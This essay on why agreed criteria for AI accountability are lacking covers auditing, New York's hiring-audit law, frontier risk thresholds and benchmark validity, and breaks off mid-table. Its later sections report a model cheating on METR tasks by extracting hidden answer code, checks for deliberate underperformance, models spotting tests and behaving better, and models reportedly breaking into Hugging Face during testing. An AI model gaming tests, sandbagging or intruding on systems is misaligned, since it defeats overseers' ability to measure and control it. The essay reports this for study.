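# Evaluation criteria and best practices in AI accountability: why they are missing and the efforts to define them

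## What would an agreed test of an AI developer consist of?

AI accountability is the practice of making the companies that build artificial intelligence answer for the risks and harms of their systems. It became a pressing policy issue from late 2022, when OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others began releasing general-purpose models to the public. A single such model can draft letters, write software and answer medical questions. Within months, millions of people were using these models. The developers tested them before release and published some of the results, but each developer chose its own tests, and outsiders had no agreed way to decide whether the results were good enough.

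In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked the public how to hold AI companies to account and received more than 1,400 comments. NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (2024) drew on them to describe accountability as a chain in which information about a system makes independent evaluation possible, and the evaluation feeds into consequences such as liability, regulation or lost business. The agency found that the standards and methods for evaluating AI systems needed much more work.

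### The terms

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens's study of European Union institutions, defines accountability more narrowly than the common use of the word to mean something like good behaviour. Under this definition, an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Here the actor is the AI developer, and the forum could be a regulator, a court or a large customer. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity. They need not come from the forum itself. Many public audit offices, for example, can expose waste but must leave it to parliament to act.

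Bovens considered transparency a precondition for accountability, but not accountability itself. A company that posts two hundred pages of test results on its website has been transparent, but it is accountable only if somebody in particular will read them, question the company about them and be able to impose consequences for a bad answer.

A forum that passes judgement also needs criteria, each with a stated measure and a pass mark. Accountants depend on criteria in their work, and ICAEW, the body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, warns that without suitable ones "any conclusion is open to individual interpretation and misunderstanding". Suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. They are reliable if similarly qualified people who apply them in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results. ICAEW adds that a rule is probably too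 vague to use if two materially different descriptions of the same facts could both count as properly prepared under it.

An evaluation is a test or study of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. An audit is an examination, by someone other than the developer, of whether a claim is true or a requirement is met. Definitions of an audit vary. The International Organization for Standardization's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (ISO, 2026) covers internal or "first-party" audits as well as outside ones, while NTIA reserves the word for independent work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) goes further, requiring deep access to non-public information for audits of frontier developers, the companies with the most capable general-purpose models. A company can run hundreds of evaluations without being audited, and an auditor may look at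 things that no test of a model would reveal, such as who in the company has the power to stop a release.

A best practice is a way of working that informed people in a field recommend, and it has no legal force of its own. A standard is a more formal document, "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", according to the 2013 entry for *standard* in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary. Companies can usually ignore a standard too, unless a law or contract makes it binding. Some standards also lack criteria that an auditor can apply directly. ICAEW gives the example of ISO/IEC 27001, a well-known information security standard, which someone must first turn into specific objectives for the company in question.

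### One sentence to check

Suppose a company says that it tested a model for serious misuse and that the model is safe to release. Before an outsider could check that claim, the outsider and the company would have to agree on six things: which harm the company means, what it measures, how it runs the test, what result counts as a pass, who does the testing and with what access, and what the company publishes.

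The example resembles a real announcement. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI said that the safeguards on its new model Astra "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. It made that judgement under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, a published policy on which severe risks the company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a given level. OpenAI gave far more detail than the one-line version above, so Astra is a fair case on which to try the six.

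An agreed test would first specify the harm it covers. "Serious misuse" could refer to cyberattacks, biological weapons, fraud, mass disinformation or sexual images of children, all of which Brundage and colleagues list under intentional misuse. OpenAI's announcement covered severe cyber harm and defined the level of ability, called "Critical", that had triggered the extra safeguards. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. These criteria don't address biological weapons, which is fine as long as nobody takes "safe to release" to cover them.

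An agreed test would also have to specify what to measure. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. It also reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber "jailbreak" tests, in which testers try to get a model past its restrictions. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had refused 59 per cent. The ExploitBench score indicates how dangerous the model would be if its safeguards failed, while the refusal rate indicates how well one of those safeguards holds. Neither measures the risk of severe harm, which also depends on who is attacking and how good the defences are. Such choices arise in any field. ICAEW notes that one firm might measure customer satisfaction by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases, and that they could reach different conclusions about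 the same customers.

The test procedure can affect the results as much as the choice of measure. Testers have to settle which version of the model they are testing, which tools it has, how many attempts it gets and how hard they will work to draw out its full ability (called elicitation). OpenAI's published capability results came from a version of Astra with special access for security work, not from the default product. That is a sensible choice for a worst-case test, but an outsider who tested the default product would get different figures. Without a written procedure, neither party could tell whether they disagreed about the model or had run different tests.

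A refusal rate of 91.5 per cent means that about one request in twelve was not refused. If attempts were independent, which real attacks are not, a person who tried eight times would have a roughly even chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI has further safeguards, including automated classifiers and later detection of abuse, so the refusal rate alone does not show whether the protection is adequate. But the announcement gives no refusal rate below which OpenAI would have held the model back. The Critical threshold marks the point at which stronger safeguards are due, but the strength required is defined only by the word "sufficiently".

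Older industries set numerical limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the US aviation rule that the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable", and one below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". AI developers more often grade risk in words. In the system card (the document that a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the model's own unintended conduct rather than misuse, as "low rather than very low". The company said it had become less certain because of recent disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour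 in cybersecurity evaluations. Two companies with quite different levels of risk could both write "low" in good faith, so the word is too vague to serve as a criterion by ICAEW's check.

Developers also tend to report safety by comparison. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in higher-risk scenarios. Such a comparison is easier to test than an absolute claim, but it is only as informative as its baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. If every company compares its new models with last year's, each release can look acceptable while the total risk keeps rising.

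The developer mostly decides who does the testing. For Astra, OpenAI undertook to work with government agencies and "select AI safety organizations", which it chose itself. The access evaluators get matters at least as much as who they are. Brundage and colleagues, in a survey of practice up to December 2025, found that most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. They could send the model requests and read the replies, but could not see its inner workings or the company's records. The survey also found that system cards often left out details of method, and that some did not name the outside evaluators who had taken part, so readers could not ask them what they had been able to check.

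An auditor can audit an AI developer before the whole industry agrees on all six points. ISO allows audits against an organisation's own policies, and ICAEW accepts criteria written for a single job, provided they are suitable and the intended readers can see them. An outsider with enough access could therefore audit OpenAI against the Preparedness Framework. That would establish whether OpenAI had kept to its policy, which is worth knowing, but not whether the policy was strict enough. Nobody could usefully compare the result with an audit of Anthropic against Anthropic's policy.

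Most of this is settled for a company's annual accounts. The harm is well understood: investors and lenders lose money when they rely on figures that are materially wrong. International Financial Reporting Standards, which ICAEW gives as an example of formal criteria, set out how to measure items such as revenue and debts, and auditing standards govern how the accounts are checked. In many countries the law requires larger companies to appoint an outside auditor, who has access to the books and whose opinion is published with the accounts. Audits still involve judgement, and they fail, sometimes catastrophically, as at Enron and Wirecard. But when those frauds came out, people could say what the auditors should have found, because accounting rules already existed. It would be much harder to say what a competent tester should have found before a harmful AI release.

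### Why earlier methods did not carry over

International bodies have written standards for managing the risks of AI, including ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, both published in 2023. Ziosi and colleagues point out that these mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems built for a particular job. For example, a developer of software that looks for tumours in X-ray images begins by stating the intended use. The developer can then identify the likely users, define the system's boundary, work out what could go wrong and decide how many missed tumours are too many. In this tradition, risk combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood, and both are estimated for a known use.

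The later steps depend on a system having a single intended use, which a general-purpose model lacks. It may help with a tax return in one conversation and with malicious software in the next. What it can do depends on how the user phrases the request and which tools somebody has connected to it. Other companies retrain the model or build it into their own products, which blurs the line between producer and user and makes it unclear who should have tested what. Ziosi and colleagues add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

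Even the unit of measurement is hard to choose. Aviation's one in a billion is a rate per flight-hour, a well-understood unit, but a general-purpose model has no obvious equivalent. A rate per conversation would average a few dangerous requests with a great many harmless ones, and a rate per attack would depend on the attackers' skill.

Developers have largely responded by measuring what a model can do rather than how likely it is to cause harm in use. They therefore set capability thresholds, such as OpenAI's Critical level, which let a company test for an ability before anyone has been hurt. But according to Ziosi and colleagues, ability is only a proxy for risk. Measuring it shows that harm is possible but often leaves out external conditions, such as who the likely attackers are, which makes it harder to justify any particular safeguard as sufficient.

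Cars, aircraft and food each have their own safety rules and inspectors. But Brundage and colleagues observe that frontier AI is entering many critical sectors at once, so no existing inspectorate covers all of it.

### How agreement forms

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, give a simple account of how ways of governing a technology become law. (They use AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.) Companies first experiment with different arrangements, and best practices emerge from the experiments. These practices inform the work of standards bodies, whose standards then pass into law. Red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully to find its weaknesses, could follow this path. One company invites outsiders to attack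 its model before release, and others copy it. Over time, people in the field learn how many attackers are needed, what skills they must have and how long the work takes. A standards body turns these lessons into a standard, and a legislature makes it compulsory.

Schuett and colleagues meant their survey of 51 experts to help with the second step. They also noted that in practice the steps often run in parallel. In spring 2023, for example, when they wrote that "best practices have not yet emerged" for the leading AI companies, the Partnership on AI, a multistakeholder body, had already begun work on shared safety protocols, and the Alignment Research Center was drafting a standard for tests of dangerous capabilities. The European Union was also negotiating its AI Act, while European standards bodies prepared to write the technical standards to go with it.

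Working in parallel saves time, and waiting can cause harm. The United States began requiring approval of medicines before sale only after the drug sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Brundage and colleagues cite this among several cases in which strict outside oversight followed a disaster. But a committee that starts early has no settled practice to write down. Legislators who act before a standard exists can still require "appropriate" testing or "adequate" safeguards, but this puts a duty on the developer while leaving someone else to decide what counts as passing.

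The four-step model also assumes that people can see the experiments. A best practice emerges when they compare what different companies did and how it turned out. In AI, much of that evidence is not public, because developers usually work with outside evaluators under confidential contracts, each with its own terms. Companies can therefore experiment for years without the field learning which of their methods work.

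## How do we know that agreed criteria are missing?

Auditors complained about the lack of AI standards before ChatGPT existed. They mostly examined narrow systems then, such as software that ranks job applicants or predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Criteria for these should be easier to write than criteria for a general-purpose model, since each system has a known use.

Some people in the industry thought that companies could audit themselves. The AI investor Kai-Fu Lee suggested that internal audits might be "better than regulations", and pointed to the way companies report on their environmental and social record. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) used the same example to point out problems with such audits. The company may choose and pay its own auditor, the auditor may struggle to get access, and a non-disclosure agreement can keep unwelcome findings secret. The paper also warned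 of "diffuse performance standards", which may leave even an auditor who gets access without firm criteria for judging the company.

### What auditors said in 2022

In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini studied what AI auditors did in practice. They identified 438 people at 189 organisations involved in AI auditing and interviewed ten leading figures. They then sent a survey to all 189 organisations and received 152 responses, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit of an AI system.

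The head of internal audit at a social media company said in an interview that there were "literally no standards" and no best practices. Other interviewees said much the same. Only 7 per cent of the auditors surveyed said they used a standardised framework and set of tools. Most had built their own, often for one kind of case.

Without agreed criteria, audits of similar products can be hard to compare. Pymetrics and HireVue both sold software for screening job candidates, and both hired outsiders to audit it. The pymetrics auditors examined the company's code and tested the software on deliberately biased data, while HireVue's auditor, a consultancy called ORCAA, read the company's documents and interviewed people inside and outside it. An employer could not have used these audits to compare the two products. Critics also objected that pymetrics had marketed its audit as "third-party", although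 the company had paid for it and several employees were co-authors. They accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit's results and keeping the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement.

Auditors also had to decide what counts as fair, which better tools would not have settled. Reid Blackman, who ran an ethics consultancy, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that no system can satisfy every measure of fairness at once. Suppose two groups of 100 people apply for a job, and 50 people in the first group and 30 in the second are qualified. A tool that picks exactly the qualified people makes no mistakes about either group, but it selects 50 per cent of the first and 30 per cent of the second. To select equal shares, it would have to turn away qualified people from the first group or accept unqualified people from the second. Somebody has to choose between equal accuracy and equal selection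 rates before an auditor can pass or fail the tool.

Auditors were also slow to learn from one another because few shared their work. Of 43 auditors asked for a link to their audit process, seven supplied any documentation and four supplied results. Several said client confidentiality prevented them from sharing more.

The survey was small, and 90 of the respondents were in the United States. Many stood to gain a good deal of business from compulsory AI audits, which 95 per cent of respondents wanted the law to require. That is a reason to discount their support for compulsory audits, but less of a reason to doubt what they said about standards, since a profession looks bad when it admits that it has none. Respondents split almost evenly, 47 per cent to 53, over whether the law should define an audit or only provide guidelines.

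NTIA opened an inquiry to the public in 2023, and it also ended with a call for better standards and methods. But people may ask for standards even when decent ones exist, because they dislike them or haven't heard of them. New York City is a stricter test because the law there required companies to carry out the audits.

### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which was enacted in late 2021 and began to apply in July 2023, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. According to *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, an employer must hire an independent auditor each year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates in the city that it uses the tool.

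The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. For a tool that selects candidates, this ratio is the group's selection rate (the share of the group's applicants whom the tool advances) divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. Suppose 600 people apply, with the following results.

| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
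|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 150 | 60 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 150 | 60 | 40% | 1.00 |
| White women | 150 | 57 | 38% | 0.95 |
| Black women | 150 | 42 | 28% | 0.70 |

If the auditor compared only men with women, the ratio for women would be 33 per cent divided by 40 per cent, or about 0.83. Comparing Black with white applicants would give about 0.87. The much lower figure for Black women appears only when the auditor looks at race and sex together, as the law requires.

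Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb used by US employment regulators, an impact ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and calls for a closer look. Neither Local Law 144 nor the city's rules for applying it set this or any other limit, so an employer whose tool scores 0.70 complies as fully as one whose tool scores 1.00, as long as it publishes the number.

So the city had specified the harm, the measure and the duty to publish, but set no pass mark. It also left much of the procedure to the auditor. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules do not specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An auditor can leave out data from certain periods, as long as the report discloses this. Employers that use the same vendor's tool can pool their data, so a published ratio may reveal little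 about any one of them. An auditor can also omit a group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, which in the example would mean fewer than 12 people. This has a good statistical reason, since one decision about a group of ten moves its selection rate by ten percentage points, but it leaves some of the smallest minorities out of the results.

Even the basic calculations were difficult. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe building software for their auditing company, Eticas.ai, to run the law's minimum set of tests. The difficulties they list include data requirements, data reliability and the impact ratios themselves.

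The law's scope was a bigger problem. The law covers a tool only if it uses machine learning or similar techniques to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this happens when the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other single factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software but have different legal duties, depending on how each describes its decision-making.

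*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested how this worked in practice. In October and November 2023, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, with up to 30 minutes for each site. The searches and a follow-up survey of the employers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit report.

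The study cannot show how many of the employers without a report, about 95 per cent of the sample, were breaking the law. An employer with no report might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law did not cover it, or might have paid for an audit and not published the result. Of the 26 employers that replied to the survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many do not. The sample also leaned towards employers that hire Cornell University graduates. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that went only to applicants.

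Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports fell below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. In a companion study, however, people in the audit industry said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell short of that rule. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding an audit would make sense for a cautious employer, because the city's maximum fine for a single continuing violation is $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.70 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

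Enforcement was weak as well. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, and according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article on a technology vendor's website, it received two in two years. Rejected applicants rarely know that a tool was involved, so few complaints are to be expected. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged the department's enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper lists faulty handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews among the findings. The department had checked 32 companies and flagged one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, a figure that AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* also gives.

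The department found one problem where the comptroller found 17, which is a poor result on ICAEW's test of consistency, although the comptroller blamed the department's reviews rather than the wording of the law. The reviews may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a briefing from another law firm, tells clients to expect more aggressive enforcement in general from the department, which has more money and staff under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. Tougher enforcement of Local Law 144 should produce more published audits, but it would not establish what ratio is good enough.

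### The same problem in frontier AI

New York's auditors at least had one measure and one kind of decision to examine. For frontier models, Ziosi and colleagues give the most detailed account of what is unsettled. They reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management, from planning to reducing risks, and list 39 open problems of three types. In eight, scientists or engineers have not agreed on an answer. In 19, AI developers' practices conflict with established risk management, or the established methods do not fit the technology. In the remaining 12, people broadly agree on what to do but do it badly or not at all.

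Scientists do not agree, for example, on how much access outside assessors need. Assessors who see only a model's outputs tend to miss risks. Access to the training data or the model's internal workings can help explain its behaviour, but may expose trade secrets or make theft easier. Ziosi and colleagues found no consensus on how to weigh these benefits and risks, or on what an outside assessment should cover and disclose.

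*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports experiments in which small neural networks were trained to act as auditors. The researchers varied how much of a model each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access in estimating how differently a simple classifier treated two groups, but access to the model's internal workings was decisive in catching a developer who passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. These were simulations, mostly on small models whose correct answers the researchers already knew, but they suggest that an access rule written for fairness audits could leave an auditor unable to detect tampering.

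Frontier AI practice conflicts with established risk management when someone has to judge a model as a whole. In older industries, a safety manager can combine separate risks into a total, and can sometimes accept an increase in one risk if another falls by at least as much. A frontier model might make cyberattacks cheaper, give some help to a would-be bomb-maker and discriminate against certain users. These harms have no common unit, and data on some of them barely exist. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers' safety frameworks mostly treat each risk separately and contain little or nothing about the total. It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

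One example of poor implementation is that developers often leave out safety margins. An engineer who calculates that a bridge can carry 40 tonnes will post a lower limit, in case the calculation is wrong or the bridge weakens. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies the same idea to the thresholds at which developers must act. The margin is meant to allow for tests that don't reveal a model's full ability, users who get around safeguards, and improvements to the model after testing. Developers also use their thresholds differently. Some treat a threshold mainly as a signal to stop development or withhold the model, while others treat it as the point at which stronger protections become necessary.

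The totals of eight, 19 and 12 are only a rough guide. Ziosi and colleagues describe their list as illustrative and warn that a topic may have few entries because nobody understands it well enough to describe its problems. Sorting the entries also took judgement, and another team might have sorted them differently.

### Are the criteria there but unused?

One could accept most of this evidence and still argue that the main problem is companies' lack of will, not a lack of criteria. The auditors whom Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed in 2022 lend this view some support, because they described problems that better criteria would not have solved. They named companies' unwillingness to be audited and the cost of an audit as the main barriers to their work. Eighty per cent had recommended changes to a system that the company did not make. Several interviewees said that company lawyers preferred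 not to know about a problem, because knowing would create a duty to fix it.

Independence is another case where the principle is clear but the practice is poor. International guidance on risk assessment already calls for independent review. Yet Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope and could sometimes veto publication of bad results. Removing that veto doesn't require a scientific breakthrough. New York's law was also clear enough for the comptroller's staff to find at least 17 possible violations that the city had missed.

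The sceptic is right about a substantial part of the problem, but full compliance would not solve the rest. If every employer in New York with a covered tool posted an honest audit tomorrow, an applicant who found a ratio of 0.70 would still have no official answer to whether the tool was acceptable. An applicant who found no report would still not know whether the employer used such a tool. The rule's vague scope also makes the sceptic's claim hard to test, because nobody can show that employers are ignoring a rule without knowing whom it covers, and Wright and colleagues could not find that out.

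The sceptic's case is weaker for frontier models, because Ziosi and colleagues attribute 27 of their 39 problems to something other than poor implementation. Some of the other 12 also involve a missing criterion, such as developers' inconsistent baselines, which they class as an implementation problem. European transport regulation has a settled baseline, requiring that a new system bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. An AI developer following the same principle would first have to choose a baseline. Until developers or regulators agree on one, two companies can both apply the principle faithfully and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

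## Why is it hard to tell from tests whether a general-purpose model is safe?

Even if developers and regulators agreed on a baseline and a pass mark, they would still need test results that predict how a model behaves once millions of people use it, and such results are hard to get. Many of the best-documented failures come from programming tests, where the questions are often public and software can check the answers. These failures also matter for safety, because OpenAI tracks autonomous software work under its Preparedness Framework.

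### Capability, propensity and risk

People may call a model safe because it cannot do harm, because it rarely does, or because releasing it would cause little harm overall. The first claim is about capability, which is what the model can do under favourable conditions. The second is about propensity, which is how often the model does something under given conditions. The third is about risk, which also depends on the users, the tools connected to the model and the safeguards around it.

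Any coding agent, a model with the tools to write and run software by itself, can delete files. A capability test can confirm this, but it doesn't measure the agent's propensity to delete the wrong ones, meaning how often it will do so. If an agent does this in one task in 400, the harm would be trivial on a spare copy of a website but could be severe on a hospital's live records, although the propensity is the same. A model with a low propensity for harm can also have a dangerous capability. For example, a model that refuses every request for malicious software may still be able to write it, and someone could retrain the model to stop refusing.

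A model cannot use an ability it lacks, whatever its propensities. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, relied on this reasoning when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release. It focused on capability, which it considers the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models. METR expects alignment, meaning how well a model's conduct matches what people intend, to matter more as capabilities improve. The reasoning also depends on the strength of the evidence that the model lacks the ability.

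### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. GSM8K, for example, is a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule) meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. It consists of school word problems, and a model scores a point for each answer that exactly matches the correct one. A high score is evidence of reasoning only if the problems call for reasoning and the model could not have reached the answers another way.

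Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how well researchers deal with this problem. They used keywords and an AI filter to narrow 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly from 2024 or earlier, to 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers chose 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models, then answered a set of questions about each paper.

About 78 per cent of the papers defined what their benchmarks measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so roughly 41 per cent of all the benchmarks had a definition broadly accepted in the field. Tests of alignment, such as those for "harmlessness", often lacked one.

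Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12 per cent took all their questions from data that happened to be at hand, and another 27 per cent took some of them from such data. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger of this with a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

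Only 16 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A score of 80 per cent on a 500-question test has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, so a two-point lead may be due to chance.

The review's percentages are approximate. Two reviewers each read a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also left out companies' private tests, which are usually harder to judge. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) gives the example of "Expert-SWE (Internal)". OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1 per cent on this test but did not disclose what it contained or how it was vetted.

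### Leaked answers and worn-out tests

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. Each of its 500 problems came from a real open-source project. The model received the project's code and a description of a bug, and wrote a fix. Hidden software tests then checked whether the fix worked. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after engineers had screened out problems that looked unfair. It abandoned the test 18 months later.

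OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. One is contamination, which happens when test questions or answers end up in a model's training data. The benchmark's problems come from public software projects, and developers train models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning stated roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns on each problem. All three reproduced an original fix or exact details of the problem text for at least some problems. This proves that the models had been exposed to those problems, but not how much the exposure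 raised their scores.

OpenAI's other reason was that many of the hidden tests were faulty. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tests. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent. Some hidden tests required a particular function name that the description never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

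That comes to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. If no model could solve those fairly, the highest fair score was about 84 per cent, and the leading model had already scored 80.9 per cent. A test this close to its ceiling is saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish good models from better ones. Contamination makes this worse, because a model that has memorised the unstated function name will pass where a more able model fails.

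OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and retracted the recommendation five months later. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. If so, the leading model must have passed broken tasks making up at least 10 per cent of the set. Some tests accepted incomplete work, so the faults could raise scores as well as lower them. Ganhotra objects that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, which outsiders could have used to recalculate scores on the sound tasks.

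Models that look nearly equal to a buyer on one benchmark can also score far apart on a newer one. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from the coding company Cognition, reports results on both the company's old test and its new one. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6 per cent on the old test to 45.5 on the new one, while SWE-2 fell from 50.0 to 23.9.

Tests of dangerous abilities saturate too. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench shows that the model can do everything in that test, but not how much more it can do. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at the network equipment company Cisco, told Axios that there is "a crisis in benchmarking" (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). If every model scores 95 per cent, he said, the companies may be training on the test.

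Harder tests of this kind are expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a cyber benchmark in which models must exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 100 flaws would cost $5 million to $10 million and would lose much of its value once the flaws became public.

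### How hard did the testers try?

When a model fails a task, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too few attempts. The model's score depends heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives it tools and returns their results. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the scaffold affects scores on SWE-bench Verified as much as the model's ability does.

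Test results also depend on the number of attempts. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of producing a working cyberattack each time it tries. A tester who runs the task once will probably record a failure. An attacker who can check whether each attempt worked has good reason to keep trying, and in 64 independent attempts the chance of at least one success is about 96 per cent.

Testers will underestimate what a dangerous model can do if they don't elicit its full capabilities. Tests of its safeguards will also make it look safer than it is if the attackers are unskilled or hurried.

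A model might also deliberately underperform on tests. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning for signs of this. METR concluded that strategic underperformance was unlikely, and OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions made METR more confident in the results. But the written reasoning may not reflect everything that drives the model's behaviour, and the answers came from the company that wanted to release the model.

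### Models that cheat or recognise a test

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long skilled people take. When METR tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden methods to get a better result. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The time-horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts.

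| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

All three methods have a drawback. Counting attempts that involved cheating as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved the tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval stretches to more than five years of full-time work. The model's propensity to cheat had made the measure of its capability unreliable, and METR did not consider any of the figures robust.

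A test of a model's propensities can mislead if the model picks up signs that the scenario is artificial and behaves better as a result. More tests of the same kind will then only produce more good behaviour. Similarly, Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because engine software detected the tests and turned up the pollution controls. Lawrence Chan, formerly a researcher at METR, told Axios that evaluators now have to work out how a model that knows it is being watched would behave elsewhere.

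It is hard even to establish how often models recognize that they are being tested. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, another evaluator, found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioning that it was in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 had. The newer model may be worse at spotting tests, or it may be better at keeping quiet about them, a possibility OpenAI raised in the model's system card.

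Testers could make their tests more realistic, but this creates new dangers if the model gets access to real systems. Axios reports that during safety testing in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without human direction.

### What a thousand clean results prove

Suppose testers have avoided all of these problems. They give a model 1,000 prompts, and it never does the harmful thing they are looking for. Its true failure rate could still be above zero.

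If a model fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians conventionally set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for *p*. The result, a 95 per cent upper bound, is very close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.3 per cent, and a model that fails at that rate would fail about 30,000 times in 10 million uses.

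| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures in 10 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
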